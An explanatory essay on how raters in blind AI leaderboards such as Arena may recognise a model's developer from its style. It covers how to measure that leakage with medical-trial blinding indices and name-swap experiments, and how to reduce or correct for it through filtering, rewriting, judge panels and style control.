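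The comparison works better for people who vote often and learn from the names Arena reveals. At the rates from early 2025, someone who voted 50 times in a day could have seen one Google model's answers 17 times and a Reka model's once or twice. The next day, that voter might recognise Google's style but not Reka's. Unequal exposure could then cause leakage, even though the extra battles don't by themselves raise a model's score.

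## How to measure leakage in a blind rating study

Researchers can measure who raters believe produced an output by asking them to guess the developer. They can measure how that belief affects ratings by showing the same outputs under different developers' names. They can also test both at once by altering the stylistic features that reveal the developer, provided the change doesn't affect quality.

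### Asking raters to guess

Researchers can test the blinding in a medical trial by asking patients to guess whether they received the real treatment or a placebo, but they rarely do. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* describes a review of 1,599 blinded trials, of which only 31 reported any test of the blinding.

Researchers often summarise the guesses with Bang's blinding index, named after the statistician Heejung Bang:

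index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

If 45 of 100 raters guess correctly, 25 guess wrongly and 30 don't know, the index is (45 − 25) / 100 = 0.20. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if correct and wrong guesses are equally common. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) counts blinding as good if the index is within 0.2 of zero, or within 0.3 by a looser standard, but describes both cut-offs as ad hoc.

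*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) used the index in a test of AI. Cardiologists reviewed 3,495 heart scans, each with an initial measurement by either an AI model or a human technician, then guessed which had made the measurement. They were right for 32.3% of scans, wrong for 24.2% and unsure about the rest. The index was 0.088 for the AI model's measurements and 0.075 for the technicians'.

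A cut-off for acceptable leakage that suits a medical trial may be too loose for a leaderboard. Suppose voters attribute 45% of a famous developer's answers to that developer, but also attribute 25% of an unknown rival's answers to the famous developer. If the famous name adds 0.30 to an answer's log-odds of winning, the difference of 20 percentage points gives the famous developer an advantage of 0.06 in log-odds, or about 10 Elo points, which is enough to reorder close competitors.

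The number of people who answer "don't know" depends partly on how researchers ask. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, report that 29% of patients gave this answer at one site of a heart trial and 72% at another. They recommend removing the option and having undecided patients pick an answer at random. In a small surgical trial described in *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, replacing "don't know" with forced guesses raised the blinding index from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group of 13 patients and lowered it from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other.

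Forced guesses are a poor measure of leakage because they include guesses from voters who had no developer in mind, and so can't have favoured one. It is better to also ask voters how sure they are. In *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?*, Gevers‐Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues (2026) asked patients with back pain whether they had received real spinal manipulation, and how certain they were on a scale from 0 to 100. Among those who had received it, the blinding index was 0.55 for the yes-or-no answers but only 0.32 when the researchers took certainty into account.

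### A baseline for famous names

Bang's index assumes that there are two possible answers and that a rater with no information is equally likely to choose either. Neither assumption holds for AI developers. If raters guessed at random among ten developers, they would be right 10% of the time and wrong 90% of the time, which gives an index of −0.8, as if something had systematically misled them. Real raters also tend to name a famous developer when they are unsure, rather than choosing each one equally often.

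Acupuncture trials have a similar problem. In one that Petroff and colleagues discuss, 33 of the 44 patients who received real acupuncture (75%) guessed that theirs was real, and so did 36 of the 45 who received sham acupuncture (80%). The index for the real acupuncture group was 0.50, which by itself suggests that the blinding failed. Petroff and colleagues therefore subtract the sham group's percentage from the real group's. The result is −5 percentage points, so the patients showed no ability to tell the treatments apart.

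The same subtraction works for developers. If raters guess "OpenAI" for 45% of OpenAI's outputs and 30% of other developers' outputs, recognition is 15 percentage points. The 30% is the rate of default guesses, which raters make whether or not OpenAI produced the output. In the leakage formula, default guesses give both sides of a comparison the same credit, so they cancel out.

Petroff and colleagues see no easy way to turn their method into a single index for more than two groups. A study of many developers can instead calculate recognition for each one and publish the full table of guesses. An average of 30% alone would not show whether raters attribute an imitator's outputs to OpenAI as often as they do OpenAI's own.

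The wrong baseline can also make raters look worse than they are. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read counselling transcripts and tried to identify those in which an AI model had played the therapist. They were right 56% of the time. The paper describes this as below the chance level of 67%, since two-thirds of the transcripts involved AI. But guessing gives 67% only if the rater answers "AI" every time. The experts answered "AI" for about 56% of transcripts, and random guessing at that rate would be right 52% of the time. They marked 57% and 60% of the two AI models' transcripts as AI, compared with 51% of the human ones. This difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that they did worse than guessing.

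### What a correct guess means

Medical researchers disagree about whether correct guesses show that blinding failed. A patient may guess correctly because the treatment worked. CONSORT, a widely used set of guidelines for reporting trials, no longer recommends reporting tests of blinding. *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression* reports a drug trial in which 26 patients correctly guessed that they had received the placebo. Twenty of them said they guessed this at least partly because they hadn't improved.

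Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, studied guesses about a treatment that turned out not to work. Women trying to conceive received either a procedure on the lining of the womb or a sham version, and the real procedure had no detectable effect on pregnancy. Among women who guessed after learning whether they had conceived, those who had were much more likely to think that their procedure was real:

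| Procedure received | Guessed "real", among those who conceived | Guessed "real", among those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 9 of 9 | 29 of 57 (51%) |
| Sham | 5 of 8 (63%) | 15 of 62 (24%) |

However, the blinding had also failed. The real procedure hurt more, and women who guessed correctly most often gave pain as the reason. Lensen and colleagues randomly chose half of the women to guess early, before they knew whether they had conceived. The index for those who received the real procedure was already 0.60.

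Voters may guess that an answer came from OpenAI because they found it excellent. If OpenAI's answers really are better, voters will name OpenAI more often for its own outputs than for others, and the answers they attribute to OpenAI will win more votes, even if the name sways no one. In a medical trial, researchers can ask patients to guess their treatment before it has had time to work. Voters see an AI answer's style and quality together, so there is no equally early moment to ask them which developer it came from.

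For the same reason, researchers can't measure the name effect by comparing voters who guessed "OpenAI" with those who didn't. Gevers‐Montoro and colleagues split their patients by whether they correctly guessed if their treatment was real manipulation or a placebo. Among those who guessed correctly, patients who received real manipulation ended with 27 points less pain on a 100-point scale than those who received the placebo. Among those who guessed wrongly, the difference was only 3 points. The researchers say they can't tell whether the belief reduced the pain or the reduction in pain produced the belief. In the placebo group, about 91% of patients whose pain had fallen substantially thought their treatment was real, compared with 54% of the others.

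### When to ask, and whom

Raters who guess the source before they rate can't base the guess on their own verdict. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, before making their own diagnosis, senior radiologists guessed whether an AI system or a junior radiologist had produced the one they were shown. The index was close to zero for both sources.

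The disadvantage of asking raters to guess the source is that it makes them think about it, which some might not otherwise do. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) asked online workers which of two texts a human had written, then which they preferred. The workers guessed at chance level on two of three tasks, but the researchers found a statistical link between guesses and preferences. The guesses may have influenced the workers' preferences, or they may have assumed that a human wrote the text they already liked.

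Asking raters to guess the source after they give their rating avoids prompting them, at least the first time, but gives the rating more chance to influence the guess. He et al. asked afterwards. Cardiologists had changed the AI model's measurements by an average of 1.85 percentage points when they were unsure who had made them, 3.64 points when they guessed "AI", and 3.38 points when they guessed "technician". Finding an error may have given them a reason to guess.

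A separate panel that doesn't vote can guess which developer produced each output. This avoids prompting the voters to think about developers, and the panel's guesses can't be affected by votes. But panel members may still treat quality as a clue, and being asked to guess may make them notice cues that voters overlook. Their accuracy is therefore more like an upper limit on how often voters recognize the developer, and only if the panel knows the developers about as well as the voters do.

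A leaderboard could combine these methods by randomly choosing some voters to guess before their first vote and others to guess after it, while not asking most voters at all. If the voters asked beforehand vote differently from everyone else, the question itself has affected their votes.

### Hidden, true and swapped names

To measure the name effect, researchers can pair each output from a famous developer with one from a lesser-known developer, then show the same pairs with the developers' names hidden, correct or swapped. They randomly assign each voter to one condition, as Haverals and Martin did in their experiment with human and AI labels, so that no one notices the names changing.

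Write *q* for the famous developer's advantage in quality, *n* for how much more its name helps than its rival's, and *ℓ* for its advantage from leakage when the names are hidden. In log-odds, its results in the three conditions are:

- true names: *q* + *n*
- swapped names: *q* − *n*
- hidden names: *q* + *ℓ*

Subtracting the result with swapped labels from the result with true labels cancels the effect of quality and leaves 2*n*, so the name effect is half the difference. The table applies this to experiments that labelled one text as human and the other as AI. The percentages are the share of raters who chose the human-written text.

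| Raters and task | True labels | Hidden | Swapped | Label effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin, people, matching a style | 52.2% | 44.7% | 38.5% | 0.28 |
| Haverals and Martin, 13 AI models, matching a style | 70.2% | 50.6% | 35.9% | 0.72 |
| Zhu and colleagues, people, rephrasing | 64.8% | 48.8% | 31.6% | 0.69 |
| Zhu and colleagues, people, summaries | 60.8% | 45.0% | 23.5% | 0.81 |
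| Zhu and colleagues, people, persuasion | 63.7% | 48.9% | 31.6% | 0.67 |

The labels affected Zhu and colleagues' raters more than twice as much as they did Haverals and Martin's human raters. Zhu and colleagues' raters were online workers who earned 42 to 60 cents a task, and some may have relied on the label to save time. The size of a name effect may therefore depend on how carefully people read, so researchers should measure it among the voters they want to study.

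We can't determine leakage from the name effect alone. If the name effect is 0.30, leakage could be zero because blind voters never think about the developer, or 0.30 because they always recognise the famous one. For AI judges, comparing ratings under true and swapped names can also reveal a preference that every judge shares, which Answer Rank Bias would miss.

Researchers can estimate leakage, *ℓ*, by subtracting *q*, the average of the true and swapped results, from the hidden result. For Zhu and colleagues' summaries, the average is −0.37 in log-odds and the hidden result is −0.20, so the estimated leakage is 0.17 in favor of the human text. Summaries were also the only task in which raters identified the human text more often than chance, at 57%. With a label effect of 0.81, the leakage formula predicts (0.57 − 0.43) × 0.81, about 0.11. On the other two tasks it predicts almost no leakage,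 and the estimates are 0.03 and 0.06.

We would expect this pattern if a belief about who wrote the text had leaked into the blind votes. But the margin of error on each estimate is at least 0.12, and the blind raters had to guess the source before choosing, which may have strengthened the effect. The experiment also compared text by people with text by AI models, so it doesn't show that developers' names leak.

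The calculation assumes that voters believe the labels. A voter who recognises Claude's style under the name "ChatGPT" may trust the style instead. If so, leakage also affects the average of the true and swapped results, and subtracting that average underestimates the leakage. Researchers can check for this by asking voters at the end whether they doubted any of the names.

### Altering the style

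Researchers can also rewrite a famous developer's answers to remove its style cues without changing the content. They randomly show blind voters either the original or the rewritten version, and ask a separate panel to guess the developer of each. If the two versions are equally good but the rewritten one is recognized less often and gets fewer votes, leakage is a likely explanation.

The hard part is rewriting outputs without changing their quality. When Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in AI judges' answers with synonyms, they had an AI model that wasn't one of the judges choose the words. In a check of 500 examples, people rated the original and altered versions as equal in quality. Mahbub and Feng also rewrote programs in a different style and confirmed that the new versions gave the same results as the originals on every test case. The judges became worse at recognising their own programs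 and better at rejecting incorrect ones. Programs suit this experiment because running them can show whether the rewriting changed what they do.

Chatbot answers are harder to disguise. Replacing two words with synonyms probably won't stop a regular user from recognising ChatGPT, and removing its tables and lists may make an answer harder to read. To allow for this, researchers can make the same changes to answers from a developer that voters don't know. Suppose removing tables lowers the unknown developer's vote share by 4 percentage points and the famous developer's by 7. The 4-point drop is evidence that voters find tables useful. The extra 3 points could be leakage, or the famous developer's tables could have been better.

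In studies of self-preference, the result can depend heavily on the comparison group. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that a judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how much more often the judge preferred its own.

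Roytburg and colleagues ran one test on the same reading-comprehension questions as Mahbub and Feng. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers, on average, a 33.5% probability of being better than a correct one. It gave other models' wrong answers a probability 7.6 percentage points higher, so the 33.5% is not evidence of self-preference. Llama 4 Scout did favour its own wrong answers, but by only 6.5 points, compared with 35.3% before the correction. About half of the results from the earlier experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated were no longer statistically significant.

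### A masking check in AI search

Evaluators can check whether removing names hides the source by asking raters to identify it from what is left. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) did this with AI models in *The Popular Get More Popular*, an audit of brand bias in AI search. They gave four models 24 shopping questions in Italian, each with five real product pages to rank. On one page in each set, they changed only the names of the brand and its product. The page ranked 0.44 positions higher under its real names than under invented ones (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.69).

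The researchers then replaced all the names on each page with placeholders and asked the models which brand the page belonged to. The models were right 38% of the time. They never identified the brand for four of the pages, but always did for two skincare pages from The Ordinary. Gemini was right in 65% of its answers and DeepSeek in 14%, so how well a page is disguised can depend on the rater.

Monaco and colleagues treat the 38% as an upper limit because their question prompted the models to guess, which they might not do while ranking. Some correct answers may also have been default guesses. A model given an anonymous page about a retinol serum might output "The Ordinary" just because the brand is popular. The researchers could test for this by giving the model a rival's serum page with the names removed and counting how often it still outputs "The Ordinary".

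The researchers also tested whether recognition affected the rankings. The models recognised some pages far more often than others, but how often they recognised a page had almost no correlation (0.10) with how much it gained from its real names. But with only 24 pages, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5. Recognition did seem to matter for product names. Restoring a product's real name raised the page by 0.24 positions if the models recognised its brand more than a quarter of the time, and by only 0.03 otherwise.

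The audit can't measure leakage, because the models never ranked the pages with the names removed. A study of AI outputs could add a condition without names and test whether recognisable outputs from famous developers do better in it than we would expect from the results with true and swapped names.

The audit also tested the effect of style. Monaco and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the pages in three styles. They accepted a version only if its numbers were unchanged, its length was within 15% of the original, and a different model found no facts added or removed. The rewritten pages rose by an average of just 0.02 positions, so changing the style doesn't necessarily change a ranking. Researchers could use the same checks when restyling chatbot answers.

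### How many votes a study needs

Suppose leakage raises a famous developer's win rate from 50% to 53%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. To compare a win rate with a known value of 50%, they need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 2,180 votes

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the variance of a vote that is equally likely to go either way.

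This formula suits a name swap in which researchers randomly put the famous name on one of two outputs for each vote. If the name has no effect, the output carrying it should win half the time. Comparing two groups of voters, such as one that sees original answers and one that sees restyled answers, requires about 4,350 votes in each group because both results contain random error.

| Win rate to distinguish from 50% | Elo points | Votes, compared with a known 50% | Votes in each of two groups |
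|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 39,200 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| 53% | 21 | 2,180 | 4,350 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,560 |

Halving the difference you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of votes you need. If recognition is 15 percentage points and the name effect is 0.30, leakage is only 0.045 in log-odds, which corresponds to a win rate of about 51.1%. Detecting it by comparing two groups would take about 31,000 votes in each.

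Measuring recognition and the name effect separately and multiplying them takes much less data. About 350 votes are enough to detect a name effect of 0.30, and about 160 guesses for each developer are enough to tell 45% from 30%. However, studies that small would leave the size of the leakage very uncertain. Multiplying the results also assumes that a guess affects a voter as much as a name on the screen does.

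These numbers assume that every vote is independent. One person's votes tend to resemble each other, because someone who likes ChatGPT's style will probably favour it repeatedly. If each voter casts *m* votes and *ρ* is the correlation between two votes by the same person, the required number of votes grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) *ρ*

With 20 votes per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 8,500 votes instead of 4,350.

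Votes on the same prompt are also related, because everyone sees the same two answers and one may be clearly better. Using the same pairs in every condition removes much of this problem, because differences in quality cancel out, but a name may still matter more for some prompts than for others. Monaco and colleagues collected 38,400 rankings in their main experiment but calculated their margins of error as if they had 24 observations, one for each question. Their estimate of 0.44 positions therefore has a wide confidence interval. They would have needed more questions to narrow it, since more rankings of the same pages would barely have helped.

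## How to reduce leakage and correct for it

Evaluators can prevent leakage by hiding whatever reveals the developer, or they can subtract the bias after the votes are in. Prevention is usually safer, because to subtract the bias, evaluators have to estimate how much of a vote came from the developer's name rather than the answer. But many of the cues that reveal a developer are part of the answer, so hiding them also changes what raters judge.

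### Hiding names and formatting

The simplest precaution is to discard votes where the conversation reveals a model's name, and this loses few votes. At Arena, this filter removes less than half as many votes as the filter for repetitive prompts.

The filter can miss answers in which a model gives itself a name unprompted, as when Kimi K2.5 calls itself Claude. A simple word search for names would catch these answers, but it would also discard valid votes on questions about OpenAI or Claude. A study that collects its answers in advance can instead replace the name a model gives itself with a neutral phrase before anyone reads the answer.

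Evaluators can remove some style cues without changing a word. In an example from Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed a story to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Its explanation was that the writing style could fit several models, but the mix of curly and straight apostrophes and some stray spaces pointed to Gemini. Standardizing all apostrophes, quotation marks and dashes would remove most of that cue.

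Speed can also reveal a model's identity. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting. An evaluator could instead wait until both answers are ready before showing them. Raters then couldn't reward a model for being fast, although users care about speed. Caoui found that Arena's voters liked reasoning models less than their benchmark scores would predict, and suggests this was because their answers were slow.

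Length and formatting are harder to hide without losing something. In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, an anonymous developer built a website for comparing it blind with its predecessor, GPT-4o. According to VentureBeat, the site's maker told both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise "its too easy to see which one is which". The maker also chose a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before it answers.

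Few users see answers like these, although VentureBeat writes that this design isolates the core experience of most users. In Caoui's Arena data from 2025, the average answer had about 995 tokens (words or pieces of words), 18 passages in bold and more than 14 bullet points. One user complained that the new chatbot had replied with a single sentence instead of a little paragraph. A test that makes both models brief can't detect that problem or measure how well a model fits the length of its answer to the question.

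A slight majority of the people who posted their results online preferred GPT-5, but they may not be typical of everyone who took the test. VentureBeat doesn't mention any check of whether voters could still tell the models apart. An instruction to be brief doesn't remove differences in tone, and many users already knew GPT-4o as the warmer model. OpenAI made both models, so its prestige couldn't have favoured either one, but people who were angry about losing GPT-4o could still have voted for whichever answer sounded like it.

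### Rewriting outputs in a common style

A more thorough method is to have an AI model rewrite every answer in the same style. Desai and colleagues tested rewriting as a way to keep human writers anonymous. They asked Gemini 4 Argon to make the style of human-written texts less identifiable while preserving their content and meaning. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the author of each original text and its rewritten version.

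| Texts | Detector | Author named, original | Author named, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Both | 41% | 15–16% |
| Published peer reviews | Both | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting helped least with stories and papers, probably because their content is distinctive. In a separate test on 34 papers, Opus saw only the title and abstract and had to name two researchers who work on the problem. For 53% of the papers, it named one of the authors.

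Desai and colleagues didn't test rewriting on AI outputs, where it might work better because two models that answer the same request share a topic, so the topic can't reveal the developer. But some of the models' telltale habits are in the content, and a rewriter told to preserve the content would keep them. For example, Gemini's news articles give invented people the same few common names, and Claude's often end with a quotation.

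Rewriting was also least effective at hiding famous authors. For the 34 stories whose writers Opus knew best, it named the author of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 after. If the same is true of developers, rewriting would be least effective at hiding those whose prestige is most likely to leak.

The rewriter also has a style, so if Argon rewrites every answer, a voter might think that Google made them all. That would favour neither side. Argon may also change Google's answers less than other developers' answers, which is a bigger problem. If rewriting makes answers clearer or blander, it would then affect some developers more than others. Using a rewriter from a developer outside the comparison would reduce this risk.

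Rewriting distorts a comparison most when style is most of what the user wants. A voter who compares two rewritten love letters is mainly judging the rewriter's work, whereas a contract summary may lose little when rewritten. Even with the summary, evaluators need to check that the rewriter hasn't corrected or introduced any mistakes.

### Delaying the reveal of names

Arena reveals the models' names immediately after each vote, which helps regular voters learn which style belongs to which developer. Withholding the names would remove that feedback, but not what voters have learned from using ChatGPT or Claude elsewhere. It could also drive voters away, since they are unpaid and many may come to find out which model they preferred, and fewer votes would mean larger random errors.

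Withholding names until the end of a session would make little difference. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes are the first in their session, so names revealed earlier in the same session can have influenced at most 30% of votes. To keep names from influencing votes in later sessions, the site would have to withhold them for days or weeks.

An evaluator can check whether the reveal affects later votes by comparing scores based only on first votes with scores based on all votes. LMArena has made this comparison to study vote order. A difference wouldn't prove that voters had learned to recognise models, though, because later battles in a session also include text from the earlier conversation.

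Arena already withholds the developer's name for unreleased models. They compete under codenames, so voters don't learn who made them even after voting. Voters may still recognise the style from the developer's earlier models.

### Using judges from several developers

When the judges are AI models, choosing them from several developers dilutes self-preference. In the medical study described earlier, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions too high on average in a list of eight. If one judge in a panel of four has that bias and the others have none, the panel's average is still off by about 0.3 positions, or roughly 30 Elo points for an average answer.

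Excluding the developer's own judge altogether is better. In a comparison between Claude and GPT, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models would vote, and the same remaining judges would assess both answers. However, this keeps the strongest judges out of comparisons between the strongest models. It may also leave some bias in place, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 writes so much like Claude that, as a judge, it might favour Claude's answers as though they were its own.

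A mixed panel doesn't remove preferences that all the judges share. Strong judges from Anthropic and Google recognise famous developers almost perfectly, so a panel of them could still favour a famous name. A weaker judge recognises fewer developers but may also be worse at judging answers. AI judges also share tastes in style. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that they put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

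Evaluators can try to limit the effect of style by scoring accuracy, clarity and other qualities separately. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that this significantly improved evaluations by AI judges, particularly of factual accuracy, but not evaluations by crowd workers. People may form one overall impression and repeat it in every score. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on more than 50,000 votes by members of the public in Britain and the United States, a single underlying factor accounted for 65% of the variation across five ratings.

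### Arena's style control

When prevention isn't practical, evaluators can correct the scores. Arena's correction, called style control, adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in style between the two answers:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = (*a* − *b*) + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + …

Each *z* measures how much the answers differ in one feature, and each *γ* is a coefficient that shows how much the feature affects votes. The computer estimates the coefficients and the models' strengths together. For length, *z* starts from the difference as a share of the total:

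*z* = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. The result is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

Suppose the coefficient for length is 0.5 and two equally strong models write answers of 600 and 400 tokens. Then *z* is 0.2, so length adds 0.1 to the log-odds that the longer answer wins, which raises its expected share of the votes from 50% to 52.5%. The formula attributes this increase to length instead of to the model.

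LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, introduced the correction in *Does style matter?* (2024). The first version adjusted for length, headings, bold text and lists, and length had by far the largest effect. Small models with an elaborate style fell in the rankings. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place with a version of ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

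In April 2025 the site tested additional terms for emojis and tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238, and no other coefficient was larger than 0.043 in either direction.

Arena still applies style control to its default text ranking, and outsiders can use the public code described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* to fit the formula with their own features. In August 2025, Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula because style affected search votes differently.

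In May 2026, Arena added a term to correct for voters' preference for the answer on the left in battles inside Direct chats. This kind of correction is much safer than style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, features that are related to the quality of the answer. If sides are assigned at random, the side a model appears on is unrelated to quality.

Style control also corrects only the leaderboard, not the votes that reward models learn from. *From Lists to Emojis* shows that a reward model can develop a strong preference for certain formats even when less than 1% of its training data is biased.

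### Cues that style control misses

Style control leaves in place any leakage through features it doesn't measure, such as Claude's dry wit.

Measuring more features wouldn't fully solve this. The formula gives each model its own strength, so it can estimate a feature's effect only if that feature varies between answers by the same model. This makes the most reliable signs of a developer the hardest to correct for. If Claude put spaces around its dashes in every answer and no other model ever did, the formula couldn't distinguish the effect of the dashes from Claude's strength.

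The formula also gives a feature the same coefficient no matter which model used it. If tables remind voters of a developer they like and emojis remind them of one they dislike, the coefficients can reflect this on average, but a single coefficient can't describe a feature that suggests a popular developer in one answer and an unpopular one in another.

Each coefficient depends on which other features the formula includes. When LMArena removed length and formatting and kept only emojis and tone, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, presumably because enthusiastic answers were also longer or more elaborately formatted, and the tone coefficient then included those effects. A coefficient for length can likewise include the effect of an unmeasured characteristic.

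### Style that raters value for good reason

Style control can also over-correct, by removing the benefit of useful formatting along with any leakage.

Suppose a table adds 0.25 to an answer's log-odds of winning, of which 0.20 comes from clarity and 0.05 from making voters think of a famous developer. The developer uses tables in 35% of its answers and a rival uses them in 5%. Correcting for tables cuts the developer's lead by 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, or about 13 Elo points. Fewer than 3 of those points came from leakage, and the other 10 or so were a fair reward for clear answers.

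Caoui's estimates suggest that tables win votes by being useful. A table adds about 0.34 to 0.41 to the log-odds of winning when users want information or practical guidance, but subtracts about 0.11 when they ask for a piece of writing. If tables mainly worked by making voters think of ChatGPT, they should help with every kind of request. But Caoui didn't measure what voters believed about the source, so some of the benefit could still be leakage.

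Voters also disagree about style. Across all requests, a table adds an average of 0.21 to the log-odds, but the effect's standard deviation across users is 0.85. If tastes follow a bell curve, as Caoui's model assumes, about 40% of users prefer an answer without a table. Using one coefficient for everyone therefore overcorrects for some voters and corrects in the wrong direction for others.

The effect of length is even less certain. In Caoui's simplest model, an increase of one standard deviation in length adds 0.09 to the log-odds. If the model lets tastes vary between users and requests, the estimate rises to 0.69. Caoui warns that the estimate also reflects completeness, because a full answer to a complicated question has to be longer. Prolific found no benefit from length. After allowing for the strength of each model, it estimated that an equivalent increase in wordiness multiplied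 the odds of winning by 0.96. The two studies differ in their voters, models and methods, so an evaluator can't simply use another site's coefficient.

Tone is just as hard to separate from quality. In LMArena's data, very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54%. LMArena's examples of these categories suggest why. The "very negative" answer correctly states that no one has ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge and calls the question nonsense, while the "negative" answer gets a riddle wrong. Correcting for negative tone could therefore raise or lower a model's rating for being correct.

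Corrections for style also need to allow for each model's overall strength. Across all votes in Prolific's data, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery multiplied the odds of winning by 1.33. After allowing for overall strength, the figure was 1.12. A correction based on 1.33 would credit flattery with wins that came from other strengths. The difference implies that stronger models scored higher on flattery. Prolific attributes it to weak models that flatter users, but such models would lower the first figure.

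Prolific re-ranked 51 models after removing the effects of flattery, length and unjustified confidence. The new ranking correlated at 0.99 with the original, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth.

### Adjusting for raters' guesses

It might seem better to correct for what voters believe. An evaluator could ask voters which developer made each answer and add their guesses to the formula:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = (*a* − *b*) + *n* *g*

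Here *g* is 1 if the voter thinks a famous developer made answer A, −1 if the voter thinks it made answer B, and 0 if the voter doesn't know. The coefficient *n* measures the name effect only if voters' guesses don't depend on the quality of the answers.

Suppose the famous developer's answer is better than a rival's for 60 of 100 requests. The better answer always leads by 1 in log-odds, so it wins 73% of the votes. Voters assume the better answer came from the famous developer, but the name doesn't affect their votes.

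| Votes | Number | Famous developer's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer is better, and voters credit it with that answer | 60 | 73% |
| The rival's answer is better, and voters credit the famous developer with it | 40 | 27% |
| All | 100 | 55% |

Voters in this example have no bias toward the famous developer, so its 55% win rate reflects better answers and a real lead of about 32 Elo points. But the answer that voters credit to the famous developer wins 73% of the time, whoever wrote it. When the formula includes voters' guesses about who wrote each answer, it therefore wrongly estimates a large name effect of 1 and no difference in strength.

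A safer way to estimate leakage is to multiply recognition by the name effect from a name swap, in which the name each voter sees is chosen at random.

This estimate will usually be rough. Suppose recognition is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of 10, and the name effect is 0.30, with a margin of error of 0.20. Leakage is then about 8 Elo points, give or take 7. Subtracting 8 points from the developer's score would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. It would be more honest to publish the unadjusted score with the likely range of leakage beside it.

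### What a careful study should report

A study that relies on blind ratings should report:

- which cues it removed, with the exact instructions it gave to the models or the rewriter;
- how many votes each filter discarded, separately for each developer;
- when raters learned the models' names, and whether scores based on first votes differ from the rest;
- which developer made each AI judge, and whether any judge rated its own developer's outputs;
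- how often raters attributed each developer's outputs to every other developer, including "don't know" answers, and when it asked them;
- scores with and without the style correction, along with the features and coefficients;
- the name effect and the likely range of leakage in Elo points, or a statement that it measured neither.

Style control can miss some leakage and also remove credit for quality, so the true score may not lie between the scores with and without it. A large difference between those two scores still shows that a model's rank depends on how much credit style deserves.

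Outsiders also need data to check these claims. Arena publishes a fraction of its votes. According to its FAQ, it doesn't release full conversation logs, but the datasets Caoui used include both models' answers, which researchers need to look for style cues. In the 2025 data, however, Caoui could follow a user only within a single session. Researchers would need to follow the same voters over weeks or months to test whether people get better at recognising developers the more they vote. A random code for each voter would make this possible, at some risk to privacy.
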